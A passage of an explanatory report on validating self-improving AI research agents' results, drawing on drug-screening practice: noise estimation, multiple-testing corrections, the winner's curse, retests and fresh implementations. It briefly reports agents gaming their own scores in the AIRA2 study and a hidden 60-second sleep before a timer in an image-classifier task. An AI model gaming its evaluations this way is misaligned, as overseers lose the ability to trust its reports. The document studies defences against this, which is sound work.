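Once a team knows the standard deviation σ, it can work out how many runs it needs to detect a true gain of Δ. If it runs the baseline and the changed program n times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The threshold has to be high enough that a change with no effect rarely passes, say zα of these standard deviations above zero. The true gain then has to be a further zβ standard deviations above the threshold, so that a real improvement usually passes. Setting Δ = (zα + zβ) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

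n = 2 × (zα + zβ)² × σ² / Δ².

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, zα is 1.645, and for 80% power zβ is 0.84. With SERA's median standard deviation of 1.2 points and a true gain of 1 point, n is 17.8, so the team needs 18 runs of each program. The table gives the number of runs for other cases, using SERA's lowest, median and highest standard deviations.

| Standard deviation | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points |
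|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 72 | 18 | 5 |
| 3.0 | 446 | 112 | 28 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use a two-sided test, which can also detect changes that make things worse and so needs a few more runs than a one-sided test. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

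Running each of 700 edits 18 times would take one GPU about 44 days at 12 runs an hour, even without the baseline runs, so a team can do this only for a shortlist. The team can save some runs by measuring the baseline many times and comparing every candidate with that result, much as a screener compares many single wells with the same set of controls. With 100 baseline runs, each candidate in the 1-point example needs 10 runs instead of 18. But the baseline changes every time the agent keeps an edit, and the team then has to measure it again.

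The formula also needs a good estimate of σ, which takes more runs than people tend to expect. After three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. After ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

It also assumes that scores follow something like a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues found that 11 of their 12 setups were consistent with this. The exception was the "Remote" filter, where the scores from ten runs fell into two groups, about 40% near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, so hardly any run scored close to the average. Sahu and Pandey estimate that it would take about 46 seeds per condition to tell this task apart from a somewhat easier one, though five or fewer are enough to show that training helps at all.

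### An agent that measures its own noise

In the first of two problems in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) adjusts the training of a small network that steers a spacecraft to a target. The score is the average final distance from the target. The system runs a fixed baseline on ten seeds, which gave an average of 4.04 m and a standard deviation of 0.26 m. It then expresses every gain in units of that standard deviation.

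During the search, the system runs each edit once. It labels the edit "confirmed" if it beats the previous best by at least one unit, "regressed" if it is worse by at least one unit, and "within noise" otherwise. This test is loose, because an edit with no effect would be labeled "confirmed" about 24% of the time if the previous best were an ordinary run. The system therefore treats these labels as provisional, and accepts a final result only if its average over fresh seeds beats the baseline by at least two units.

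After 57 experiments, the agent's best configuration averaged 0.101 m over ten new seeds, 15 units better than the baseline. In a second problem, docking without entering a forbidden zone, the margin was 5.2 units. Requiring a margin of two units is demanding when both averages come from ten runs, because two units is about 4.5 standard deviations of the difference between them.

The docking problem also shows how a poor noise estimate can mislead. The researchers undid the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones mattered. When they had measured the noise on only a few seeds, the change to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's weights) seemed important, but it no longer stood out after they measured the noise again on ten seeds.

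The unit comes from the baseline, which is a weakness because noise changes as a program improves. In the first problem, the best configuration had a standard deviation of 0.007 m, compared with 0.26 m for the baseline. A further improvement from 0.101 m to 0.080 m would be three of the best configuration's standard deviations, but less than a tenth of one of the baseline's. A loop still using the old unit would reject that improvement as noise, so the noise needs to be measured again whenever the baseline has changed a lot.

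Each problem also had only one agent run. The fresh seeds show that the final configuration works reliably, but a second search from the same starting point might have found a better or worse one.

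## Deciding what counts as a hit after many attempts

Once a team knows how much a score can vary by chance, it can set the threshold for a hit. The threshold should depend on how many candidates the team tests, because a result that would be remarkable in a single test regularly occurs by chance in a hundred thousand tests.

### The three-standard-deviation threshold

Many screeners call a compound a hit if its reading is at least three standard deviations from the library's average. The average is a reasonable stand-in for "no effect" because most compounds do little or nothing. If readings follow a bell curve, a compound with no effect passes in the direction of interest about 0.135% of the time, or once in 740 tries. A library of 100,000 compounds would therefore give about 135 false hits.

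Paonessa, Siciliano and colleagues (2022), in *Gametocyte-specific and all-blood-stage transmission-blocking chemotypes discovered from high throughput screening*, used this threshold in a search for drugs that stop malaria from spreading. They tested 119,059 compounds on gametocytes, the form of the parasite that mosquitoes pick up from human blood. The threshold came to 41% inhibition, and 960 compounds passed it. If none of the compounds had worked, chance would have produced about 161 hits, so up to about a sixth of the 960 could be false positives.

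The threshold also misses a lot. Hanley (2019), in *The Distribution of Standard Deviations Applied to High Throughput Screening*, reanalysed a screen of 329,176 compounds against the bacterium *E. coli* by fitting a bell curve to the inactive ones. Of the 2,390 compounds beyond three standard deviations, Hanley expected 485 to be inactive. But about 27,000 compounds in the library did not fit the inactive curve, and most of them had readings well within its range. The threshold caught only about 7% of these. ("Active" here means statistically different from the rest, which is a long way from useful as a drug.)

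Screeners can tolerate both errors because the threshold is only the first round of selection. Large drug screens usually measure each compound once, according to *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology*. Retesting 960 compounds adds little work after testing 119,059.

An agent tests far fewer candidates than a drug screen does. If it tried 700 changes that had no effect, about one would pass a threshold of three standard deviations by chance, provided the team knew the baseline score precisely. But if the standard deviation were 1.2 points, the threshold would be 3.6 points, and many real gains are smaller than that.

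### Correcting for the number of attempts

Two standard methods adjust a threshold for the number of tests. Both start from the p-value, the probability that a candidate with no effect would score at least as well as the one being tested.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. A team that tries 700 changes and wants at most a 5% chance of even one false hit accepts only p-values below 0.05/700, or about 0.00007, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.8 standard deviations. In a gene-silencing screen that *ZetaSuite* uses as an example, correcting for about 15,000 tests raises the cutoff from 3 to 4.97 standard deviations.

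Detecting a 1-point gain when the noise is 1.2 points takes 63 runs per program at the Bonferroni threshold for 700 changes, compared with 18 without the correction.

The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted candidates that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *High Dimensional Variable Selection with Error Control* describes. The team picks a rate q, say 10%, and sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, and accepts the first k candidates.

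With 700 changes and a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit for the twentieth-smallest p-value is 20 × 0.1/700, or 0.0029. If 20 changes qualify, about two will be false on average. Bonferroni at the same 10% would require a p-value below 0.00014 for each change. *Quantitative transcriptomic and epigenomic data analysis*, a guide to large genetic datasets, recommends the looser standard for its field because researchers usually check the main results again. The same reasoning applies to drug screens, and Shterev, Dunson and colleagues (2018) developed a form of false-discovery-rate control for them in *Bayesian Multi-Plate High-Throughput Screening of Compounds*.

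Both corrections need the true number of attempts, which the agents in Epoch AI's experiment did not fully report.

### The winner's curse

A change can pass a sensible threshold and still be worth much less than its score suggests. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true value, an effect called the winner's curse, because the top candidate usually owes its rank partly to luck.

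Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On average, the best change will score 2.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, above its true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this inflation as 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of 16. For the best of 700 it is about 3.1, so most of the inflation comes from the first hundred attempts.

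If the changes do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let e be the standard deviation of the noise, s the standard deviation of the true effects, and κ the factor for the number of candidates. The winner then leads the average candidate by about

κ × √(s² + e²),

and the real share of that lead is s² / (s² + e²). The table applies this to 100 changes with noise of 1.2 points.

| Spread of true effects (s) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
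|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

These leads are measured against the average candidate, which may be worse than the baseline. If the typical edit lowers the score by a point, the winner in the second row looks 2.3 points better than the baseline but is really half a point worse.

An agent's log contains most of what a team needs to estimate s, because the spread of the measured scores combines the true spread with noise. Hu and Tang used such estimates to shrink the winners' leads in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test questions, the average adjusted lead was within 0.6 points of its value on new questions, compared with 5.0 points for the unadjusted lead. However, the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

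A more direct remedy is to score the winners again, because the noise in the new scores did not affect which candidates were chosen. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) did this in a search for reward functions, the formulas that determine a reinforcement-learning agent's reward for its actions. The agents had to solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Random search and CMA-ES each tried 120 reward functions. Random search drew all of its candidates in advance, while CMA-ES shifted its guesses toward candidates that had scored well. Each score was an average over two puzzles, with three training seeds per puzzle. Metoyer then retrained agents with the top three reward functions from each method, using ten new seeds per puzzle.

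The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, from 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497. The random-search finalists' scores rose, from 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510 to 0.632, 0.626 and 0.619. Every random-search finalist now ranked above every CMA-ES finalist, reversing the order from the search.

The winner's curse predicts the falls but not the rises. Metoyer notes that the new seeds may have differed from the old ones but did not test this. If the new seeds were easier, the search overstated the CMA-ES finalists' performance by even more than the drop.

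The second set of scores was also used to pick a winner for each method, so those scores are a little biased too. In a final test with 20 more seeds, the chosen CMA-ES reward averaged 0.593 on the two puzzles and the chosen random-search reward averaged 0.581. Metoyer found no reliable difference between them on either puzzle. On a third puzzle that neither search had used, the CMA-ES reward did clearly better.

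### When every round uses the same benchmark

Repeating a training run with new seeds guards against a lucky run, but not against a change that happens to suit the benchmark's particular questions. Such a change will score well on those questions every time, so an agent that uses the same benchmark in each round will keep it and build on it.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three problems. Picking the best of several candidates in one round favors lucky ones, and testing over many rounds makes at least one error more likely. A Bonferroni correction handles these two simpler problems. The third arises when an agent sees its scores and bases later changes partly on how earlier ones did on the same questions. Bonferroni doesn't handle this because it assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

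Hu and Tang measured how much this misleads a loop. In each generation, a Qwen model was given its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed selection set. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by type), Banking77 (sorting customers' banking queries) and GSM8K (school math problems).

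They pre-registered the main study's design and five hypotheses before the first run. They compared selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions, with eight seeds for each setting. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

With 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised their own scores by 12.5 points, but the final instructions scored 0.6 points lower than the starting instruction on held-out questions.

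Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, and the larger model's rose from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, the loops gained little at any size. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. One rule chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Its instructions scored 1.6 points lower than those from the simple keep-if-better loop, a difference that could easily be chance.

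The most misleading reports came from loops that had little left to gain. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that already worked well. In the first four runs on each task, the average reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0.0. An agent working on a well-tuned system also has little left to gain, so its reported gains may be similarly misleading.

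Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on a small audit set of 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The audit used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. It removed the bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of a few points would still take several hundred questions.

Sun and colleagues wanted to keep reusing one evaluation set and still guarantee that the accepted changes are real. Their rule, REUSE, first restricts what the agent learns from that set to which candidate, if any, the rule accepted in each round. The agent sees no scores from the set and does its everyday testing on separate development data.

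The reused set can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and the possible lists can be counted. If each round has K candidates and the rule has accepted p changes in the first t − 1 rounds, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. Within any one history, the next candidates would be the same whatever the evaluation set contained, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE applies a correction like Bonferroni's across all of the histories. At round t, each candidate gets the error budget

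δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the acceptable chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The first two factors spread the budget over rounds and over the number of accepted changes.

With eight candidates a round and α = 5%, REUSE's error budget in the first round is 0.0016 per candidate. By round 10, after two accepted changes, it is about 0.000000002. A Bonferroni correction for 200 rounds would give every candidate 0.00003, so REUSE is much more lenient at the start of a search and much stricter later.

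Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts forest cover type from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. They ran 30 searches with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 with 10,000, and counted an accepted change as false if it did not improve results on 50,000 held-out examples.

| Rule | Evaluation examples | Held-out gain (points) | Changes accepted per search | False changes in 30 searches |
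|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best if it improves the score | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Keep the best if it improves the score | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE did much better than Bonferroni on the small set, perhaps because it is lenient early on, when large improvements are easiest to find. But it did no better than a simple loop that kept the best candidate. Nearly one in five of the changes that loop accepted were false improvements, yet its final program was just as good. Together with Hu and Tang's results on stricter rules, this suggests that strict acceptance does little for a team that only wants a better program. It is much more useful when the team wants to know which changes work, for instance to carry them over to a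 larger model.

REUSE would not work with autoresearch as it stands, because autoresearch shows the agent every score. The forest task was also easier in one respect than many agent benchmarks, because reusing its 2,000 examples did far less damage than reusing the 16 questions in Hu and Tang's loops. After 200 rounds, the simple loop's score overstated its gain by only 0.43 points.

### Why long searches go wrong

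Agents often stop improving in long searches, and some get worse. Earlier researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which the agent fits the quirks of its validation data and so does worse on new data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to noise in how agents score themselves.

Meta tested its research agent AIRA2 on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and ranked it by the percentile it would have reached among the human entrants. The developers first let the agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as earlier systems did. Performance peaked early and then declined, with the agents at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72.

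The team then moved scoring from the agents to a separate program. The team split the labeled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. The agents never saw the labels for either 10% set. With this change, the agents reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72 hours.

This experiment alone can't separate noise from the other problems, because the new procedure also stopped agents from gaming their scores and removed bugs in their scoring code. A second comparison gives stronger evidence against overfitting. If the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search, choosing the final entry by those scores should have worked worse and worse as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched 10% made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add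 that overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, also blame noise, but they found that using a fixed set of tasks was not enough to solve the problem. They studied agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts, memories and skills (written instructions for a kind of task) while the underlying model stays the same. The study covers seven methods, six models and 1,030 separate searches. They argue that agents propose helpful changes but the selection step fails to identify them.

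One test of selection used 100 skills, each run 8 to 15 times on each of 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. The selector was given one run per skill and task, and the remaining runs measured true quality. Given two skills, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Of the skills it accepted as improvements, 62.1% were worse than having no skill, compared with 30.5% of the whole pool, but the uncertainty on the 62.1% is so large that the selector may have been no worse than random choice. Language models that judged the skills from the full record of each run did no better.

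Errors of this kind add up over a search. Zeng and colleagues took 16 finished searches and reran every intermediate version eight times per task. The scores recorded during the searches had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the reruns the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

Zeng and colleagues' evidence that helpful skills exist is more mixed. The best of 100 skills solved 57.5% of runs on new tasks, against an average of 49.2%. But each skill had only 160 runs, so the standard deviation of its score could be as high as 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good skills could lead by 8 or 9 points through luck alone. In a separate comparison that allows for this, choosing the best skill for each task gave 3.3 to 3.4 points more than luck would explain, so the gains seem real but small.

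These results differ from AIRA2's, probably because the real differences between candidates were larger in some studies than in others. Kaggle solutions are whole programs and can be much better or worse than one another, as in the last row of the winner's-curse table. One written skill changes an agent's success rate by a few points at most, and a single pass-or-fail run per task can't detect a change that small. The first instruction rewrites in Hu and Tang's TREC loops were often large improvements, and even crude selection produced real gains there.

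The result for Terminal-Bench may not apply to Karpathy's kind of loop either, since validation loss is steadier than a pass-or-fail score. Zeng and colleagues note that searches over programs with deterministic scores have made steady progress, but did not test any such searches.

### A pass rule fixed in advance

A team can avoid most of these problems by using the search to nominate candidates and then testing the nominees once on new data. It has to choose the test and the rule for passing beforehand, since otherwise it can adjust the rule until something passes.

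*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports three attempts to improve a coding agent built on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, for a competition in which agents fix bugs in public software projects. AI agents built the variants and ran the experiments, and a human owner approved the machine time and the releases. In each attempt, they screened two or five variants on 48 tasks, with two runs per task, and selected the one that scored highest. They then settled on the new tasks, the pass rule and the analysis script before running the selected variant and the unchanged agent once on the new tasks.

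To pass, a variant had to gain at least 3.45 points, or two more of the 58 tasks on the public leaderboard, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. The test treated software projects as the independent units because tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together. The gain also had to appear in at least three projects and persist when any one of them was excluded, and the agent could not take more than 1.2 times as long.

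Simulations run before the first use showed that a variant with no effect would pass less than 2% of the time, but 32% to 41% of the time if someone dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results.

| Variant | Lead in the screen (points) | Average lead if all variants were equal | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, best of five | +6.2 | 2.4 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| Second, best of two | +1.0 | 1.2 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
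| Third, best of two | +5.2 | 1.2 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

None of the three leads passed. The first had looked especially convincing because all five variants beat the unchanged agent. But all five comparisons used the same baseline score, the lowest from that agent's three sessions on those tasks, and a low baseline makes every variant look better.

The third variant solved 118 of 512 runs, against 97 for the unchanged agent. The difference is 2.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, so the variant very probably was better on those particular tasks. The p-value is weaker because it measures the evidence that the gain would hold in other software projects, and much of the gain came from three projects. Nguyen records the variant as "not confirmed" rather than ineffective, because a test of that size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time.

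A strict rule like this will reject some real improvements. The team still had good reason not to relax it after seeing a p-value of 0.04, which is below the usual 0.05, because they had tried three candidates by then. A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.025 threshold by three, which gives a limit of 0.0083.

Nguyen concludes that the screen should stay small, because ranking the variants reliably would take about 830 runs each, more than a confirmation uses. New tasks are scarcer than runs. The third variant had to be tested on the same 128 tasks as the second, and its developers already knew the second variant's result when they built it. The experiments used 479 of the 579 validated tasks. Of the remaining 100, 68 came from a single project, which leaves too few projects for another confirmation.

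## Confirming a hit with repeat runs, dose–response and a fresh implementation

An initial hit usually rests on one reading of one sample. According to the review *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia*, screeners usually confirm the hit at up to ten concentrations, then buy or make a fresh sample and test that. Before that, many teams retest the original sample at the original concentration. Each step changes something the previous step kept the same, so it can catch an error the previous step missed.

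### The steps in a drug screen

In *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* (2018), Demeulemeester, Blokken and colleagues looked for compounds that stop the HIV enzyme integrase from binding to a human protein that helps the virus enter the cell nucleus. They screened 25,608 compounds at one concentration, and 409 reduced binding by at least 50%.

The team retested all 409 in duplicate with the same assay, and 126 fell below 50%. Ordinary measurement noise explains few of these failures. The screen's median Z′ was 0.76, so if both controls varied equally, a control well had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. An inactive compound would have had to read 12 standard deviations too high to pass. Some of the 126 were probably weak inhibitors that read just above 50% the first time and just below it the second. Others may have come from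 accidents such as a badly filled well. The duplicate readings agreed closely, but both came from the same dilution, so a dilution error would have affected both.

A retest cannot reveal an error in the assay or the sample. Of the 283 compounds that passed the retest, 185 failed a counter-screen for compounds that interfere with the assay's light signal.

A retest is also hard to interpret if the conditions change. *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Clostridium perfringens ε-Toxin Cytotoxicity* describes a search for drugs against a bacterial toxin in which only 158 of 915 hits passed the retest, partly because the team had raised the dose of toxin. Some of the other 757 may have been real inhibitors that were too weak to work at the higher dose.

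The next step is a dose–response curve. Demeulemeester and colleagues tested the remaining 98 compounds in a series of threefold dilutions, starting at the screen's concentration of 50 micromolar. The usual curve is

inhibition = 100 × cʰ / (cʰ + IC50ʰ),

where c is the concentration, IC50 is the concentration that gives half of the full effect, and h is the Hill slope, which measures how steeply the curve rises. Fourteen of the 98 had an IC50 below 10 micromolar. A compound whose effect doesn't follow its concentration at all is unlikely to be a real inhibitor.

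The slope of the dose–response curve can also help identify aggregators, which often have steep curves because they clump only above a certain concentration. With a Hill slope of 1, going from 10% to 90% inhibition takes an 81-fold increase in concentration, but with a slope of 3 it takes only about a fourfold increase. *A pragmatic approach to hit validation following biochemical high-throughput screening* (Martin, Rigoreau and McLoughlin, 2017) combines the slope with a second check, measuring the IC50 at two enzyme concentrations. A shift in the IC50 suggests that the compound does not act specifically. In one of their projects, these two checks singled out a promising family of compounds, whereas an orthogonal assay had raised no concerns about any of the compounds.

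The last step is to retest the hit with a new sample. Stored compounds can break down, and some carry the wrong label or contain an impurity that causes the effect. Demeulemeester and colleagues sorted their 23 best compounds into 12 families and bought the hits again. Five no longer worked, which left seven.

A new sample needs checking as well. *Identification of Compounds with Anti-Proliferative Activity against Trypanosoma brucei brucei Strain 427* first confirmed each compound's molecular weight and required a purity above 85%. Buying the compound again may not remove an impurity if the supplier purifies it the same way. Martin and colleagues describe false hits caused by residue from purification columns, and recommend remaking the compound and purifying it differently.

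*High-throughput screening to discover inhibitors of the CarD·RNA polymerase protein–protein interaction* (Stefan, Velazquez and Garcia, 2020) gives counts for the whole sequence of checks in a search for tuberculosis drugs. The team retested 422 hits from the same stock plates and dropped 202. After further checks, 100 compounds went on to dose–response tests and 59 passed. The team ordered fresh samples of 33. Two had broken down or were not the compound on the label, and 11 of the other 31 had no effect. Eight compounds still looked like hits, but they all had steep dose–response curves and turned the solution cloudy at the concentrations where they worked, so they were aggregators.

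Passing a retest and a dose–response test therefore doesn't show that an effect is specific. Gilberg, Stumpfe and Bajorath (2017), in *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference*, studied 327,532 compounds in PubChem, a public database of screening results. Each had been tested in more than 257 primary assays, and the median compound was active in 0.4% of them. But 41,609 were active in more than 1.8%, or at least five assays each, and 93.1% of those were also active in confirmatory assays, which measure a dose–response curve.

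Some of these compounds may really act on several targets, but many projects would have to reject those too. A compound tested in hundreds of assays has many chances to be active in a confirmatory one, so the 93.1% is not the probability that a single hit will be confirmed.

### New seeds

The table matches each step in confirming a screening hit with a counterpart for checking an AI agent's result. These matches are inferences, and the evidence is strongest for new seeds and new programs.

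| Screener's step | Error it catches | Counterpart for a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the same sample | A lucky reading or an accident in one well | Run the same program with new seeds |
| Test a range of concentrations | An effect that doesn't follow the dose, or follows it too steeply | Vary the strength of the change, the model size or the training length |
| Test a new sample after checking its identity and purity | Wrong, degraded or contaminated stock | Write a new program from a description of the idea |

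Some agents do not even retest a hit. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns published papers into research tasks for agents, the weaker models more often accepted gains smaller than the reported standard error.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) shows how far a leading result can fall when it is repeated with new seeds. It describes an AI system that learns to detect faked medical images over 20 rounds. The best score in the study was 87.0, but the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5 in two further runs with different learning data. The paper reports the average of all three, 79.3, which is about the same as a control that did no learning. That average is biased upward because it includes the 87.0 that made the configuration stand out. The two new runs alone average 75.5, about four points below the control. Another configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, averaging 4.5 points above the control. The paper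 calls this a genuine improvement, but two runs are weak evidence for it.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* averages results over fresh seeds only, which excludes the lucky run, and requires the spacecraft to obey the safety constraint on every fresh seed.

A gain measured with one random seed can become a loss with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a model to improve by training on its own answers. One of them, majority voting, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The first run had used more test problems, but it still showed a gain when rescored on the 175 problems used in the other runs. Another method, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

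Sahu and Pandey considered gains of the size that other researchers report for computer-using agents, along with the variation they had measured in their own runs. They found that a single run would show the correct sign of such a gain only slightly more than half the time. Their own earlier negative results, such as no successes in five attempts, were also too weak to show that a method fails. An agent that retests only its successes will never recover the good ideas it discarded after one unlucky run. Screeners accept the same loss, but an agent has far fewer candidates and could retest some near misses.

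Running the agent again is a different test from running its program again. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated whole agent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on scientific prediction tasks. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as a stronger base model, recurred in nearly every run. On one task, the gain depended on finding an unusual way to restate the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. That success rate is weak evidence about whether the idea works, but it matters when deciding how many times to run the agent.

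### Varying the amount of a change

Many edits to a training program have something like a dose. An agent might add a term to the loss with a weight of 0.1, or replace a fifth of the training data. The team can try several weights or shares and see whether the gain changes with them.

The most useful dose to test may be zero. With the new term's weight set to 0 and the rest of the edit unchanged, the program should score the same as the baseline. If the gain remains, it comes from something else in the edit. A full gain at a hundredth of the original weight would be suspicious for the same reason. The shape of the curve is harder to judge than in a drug screen, because many real improvements, such as a higher learning rate, help up to a point and then hurt.

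Training length can also serve as a dose. Running an edit for 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes would probably show whether it speeds up early learning and then stalls. The four runs take 75 minutes per seed for each program.

For edits with an adjustable strength, measuring a dose–response curve takes more runs than a simple retest. If a retest takes 36 runs, 18 of each program, a curve with runs spread evenly over five strengths, from zero to full, takes about 72 for the same power, even if the gain grows linearly with strength. The extra runs help show what causes the gain, so they make sense only for a few candidates.

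*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) offers a partial example. It trained research agents at two sizes, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, with three training seeds each. The average gains were 4.4% and 4.0%. This suggests that the method isn't tied to one model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a dose–response curve.

Some artifacts also show a dose–response. If an edit leaks test answers into training, leaking more of them will raise the score further, just as a fluorescent compound glows more brightly at a higher concentration.

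### A new program for the same idea

Repeat runs with new seeds use the same code, so any bug or undocumented trick in it will remain. A program written from a description by someone who has not seen the original code should lack the trick unless the description includes it. In Fulcrum's image-classifier task, a new program that trained on shrunken images first would have reproduced the real speedup without the 60-second sleep before the timer started.

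Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much of a gain comes from the idea and how much from the particular program. They wrote each idea on a card that stated what a program had to do and which choices were left open. Language models wrote many independent programs for each card. The study covers 3,048 such assignments on 31 tasks, all classification problems on small tables of data. The baseline was gradient boosting, a standard method.

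The main results come from a follow-up on 18 of the tasks, with four ideas per task. DeepSeek models wrote the programs in two setups. In "Bounded", the model had at most four calls, and in "Agentic", it worked as a coding agent that could read and edit files. Ning and colleagues scored five programs per idea on development data, chose the idea with the best average, and kept its best program. They then compared that program with 12 fresh ones for the same idea on a separate test set.

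| Average gain over the baseline (points) | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the development data | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on the test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on the test data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The winner's curse can explain much of the drop from the first row to the second, though the data and the amount of training data also changed. It can't explain the drop from the second to the third, because those programs were scored on the same test. The selected program included choices that kept working on new data but were not part of the idea. Its advantage over fresh programs was 0.38 points in the Bounded setup (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 in the Agentic one (0.05 to 1.12). In both setups, this advantage was more than half of the selected program's gain over the baseline.

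The advantage is uneven across tasks, with a median of only 0.03 points in the Bounded setup and 0.02 in the Agentic one. The average stays positive when any single task is removed, ranging from 0.20 to 0.40 for Bounded and from 0.14 to 0.48 for Agentic.

These figures include programs that crashed or strayed from the card, which were penalized. When Ning and colleagues kept only ideas whose programs all ran and followed the card, the Agentic advantage was 0.33 points, and it fell to 0.01 without the CNAE-9 task. The selected program led by 5.7 points on that task, which has 108 test items, so nearly all of the advantage comes from about six items. The Bounded advantage fell from 0.29 to 0.08 without its most influential task. The study shows that a selected program can make its idea look considerably better than it is, but it is weak evidence for how often this happens.

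Programs written for the same idea could score very differently. On one task, the idea was to add products of pairs of features, and its card also allowed changes to the learner's settings. Three programs for it got 221, 217 and 212 of 231 test items right, against 216 for the baseline, so the idea looked like a gain, a near tie or a loss depending on the program. For a more typical idea, 12 programs scored within two test items of each other.

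Rerunning the same programs with new seeds would have missed most of this variation. In the follow-up, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.0 to 1.2 points between programs for the same idea and less than 0.5 between seeds. More than three-quarters of the programs had exactly the same accuracy on all three seeds. A team with a fixed budget would learn more from a new program than from a second seed, unless writing and checking a program cost about ten times as much as running it. In the study it cost about three or four times as much. With large models, a training run can cost far more than writing the code, so a new program each time would be an even better choice if programs vary as much there.

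The averages hide differences between ideas, though. For early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-back data stops improving, nearly all the variation came from seeds.

Writing several programs per idea did not clearly help the researchers choose better ideas. They planned four main comparisons between ways of choosing, such as one program per idea against the average of five, and found no reliable difference in any. The baseline already scored above 95% on many of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

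A new program needs an identity check, just as a new chemical sample does. Ning and colleagues had a language model compare each program with its card, without showing the model the scores. As controls, they included 144 programs paired with the wrong card and 144 empty programs, and the model flagged them all. But one program that passed both of its reviews crashed when it ran.

A fresh implementation may fail because whoever wrote it made a mistake or stopped too soon. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, notes that agents tend to stop early. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against an idea, and the team should check why it failed.

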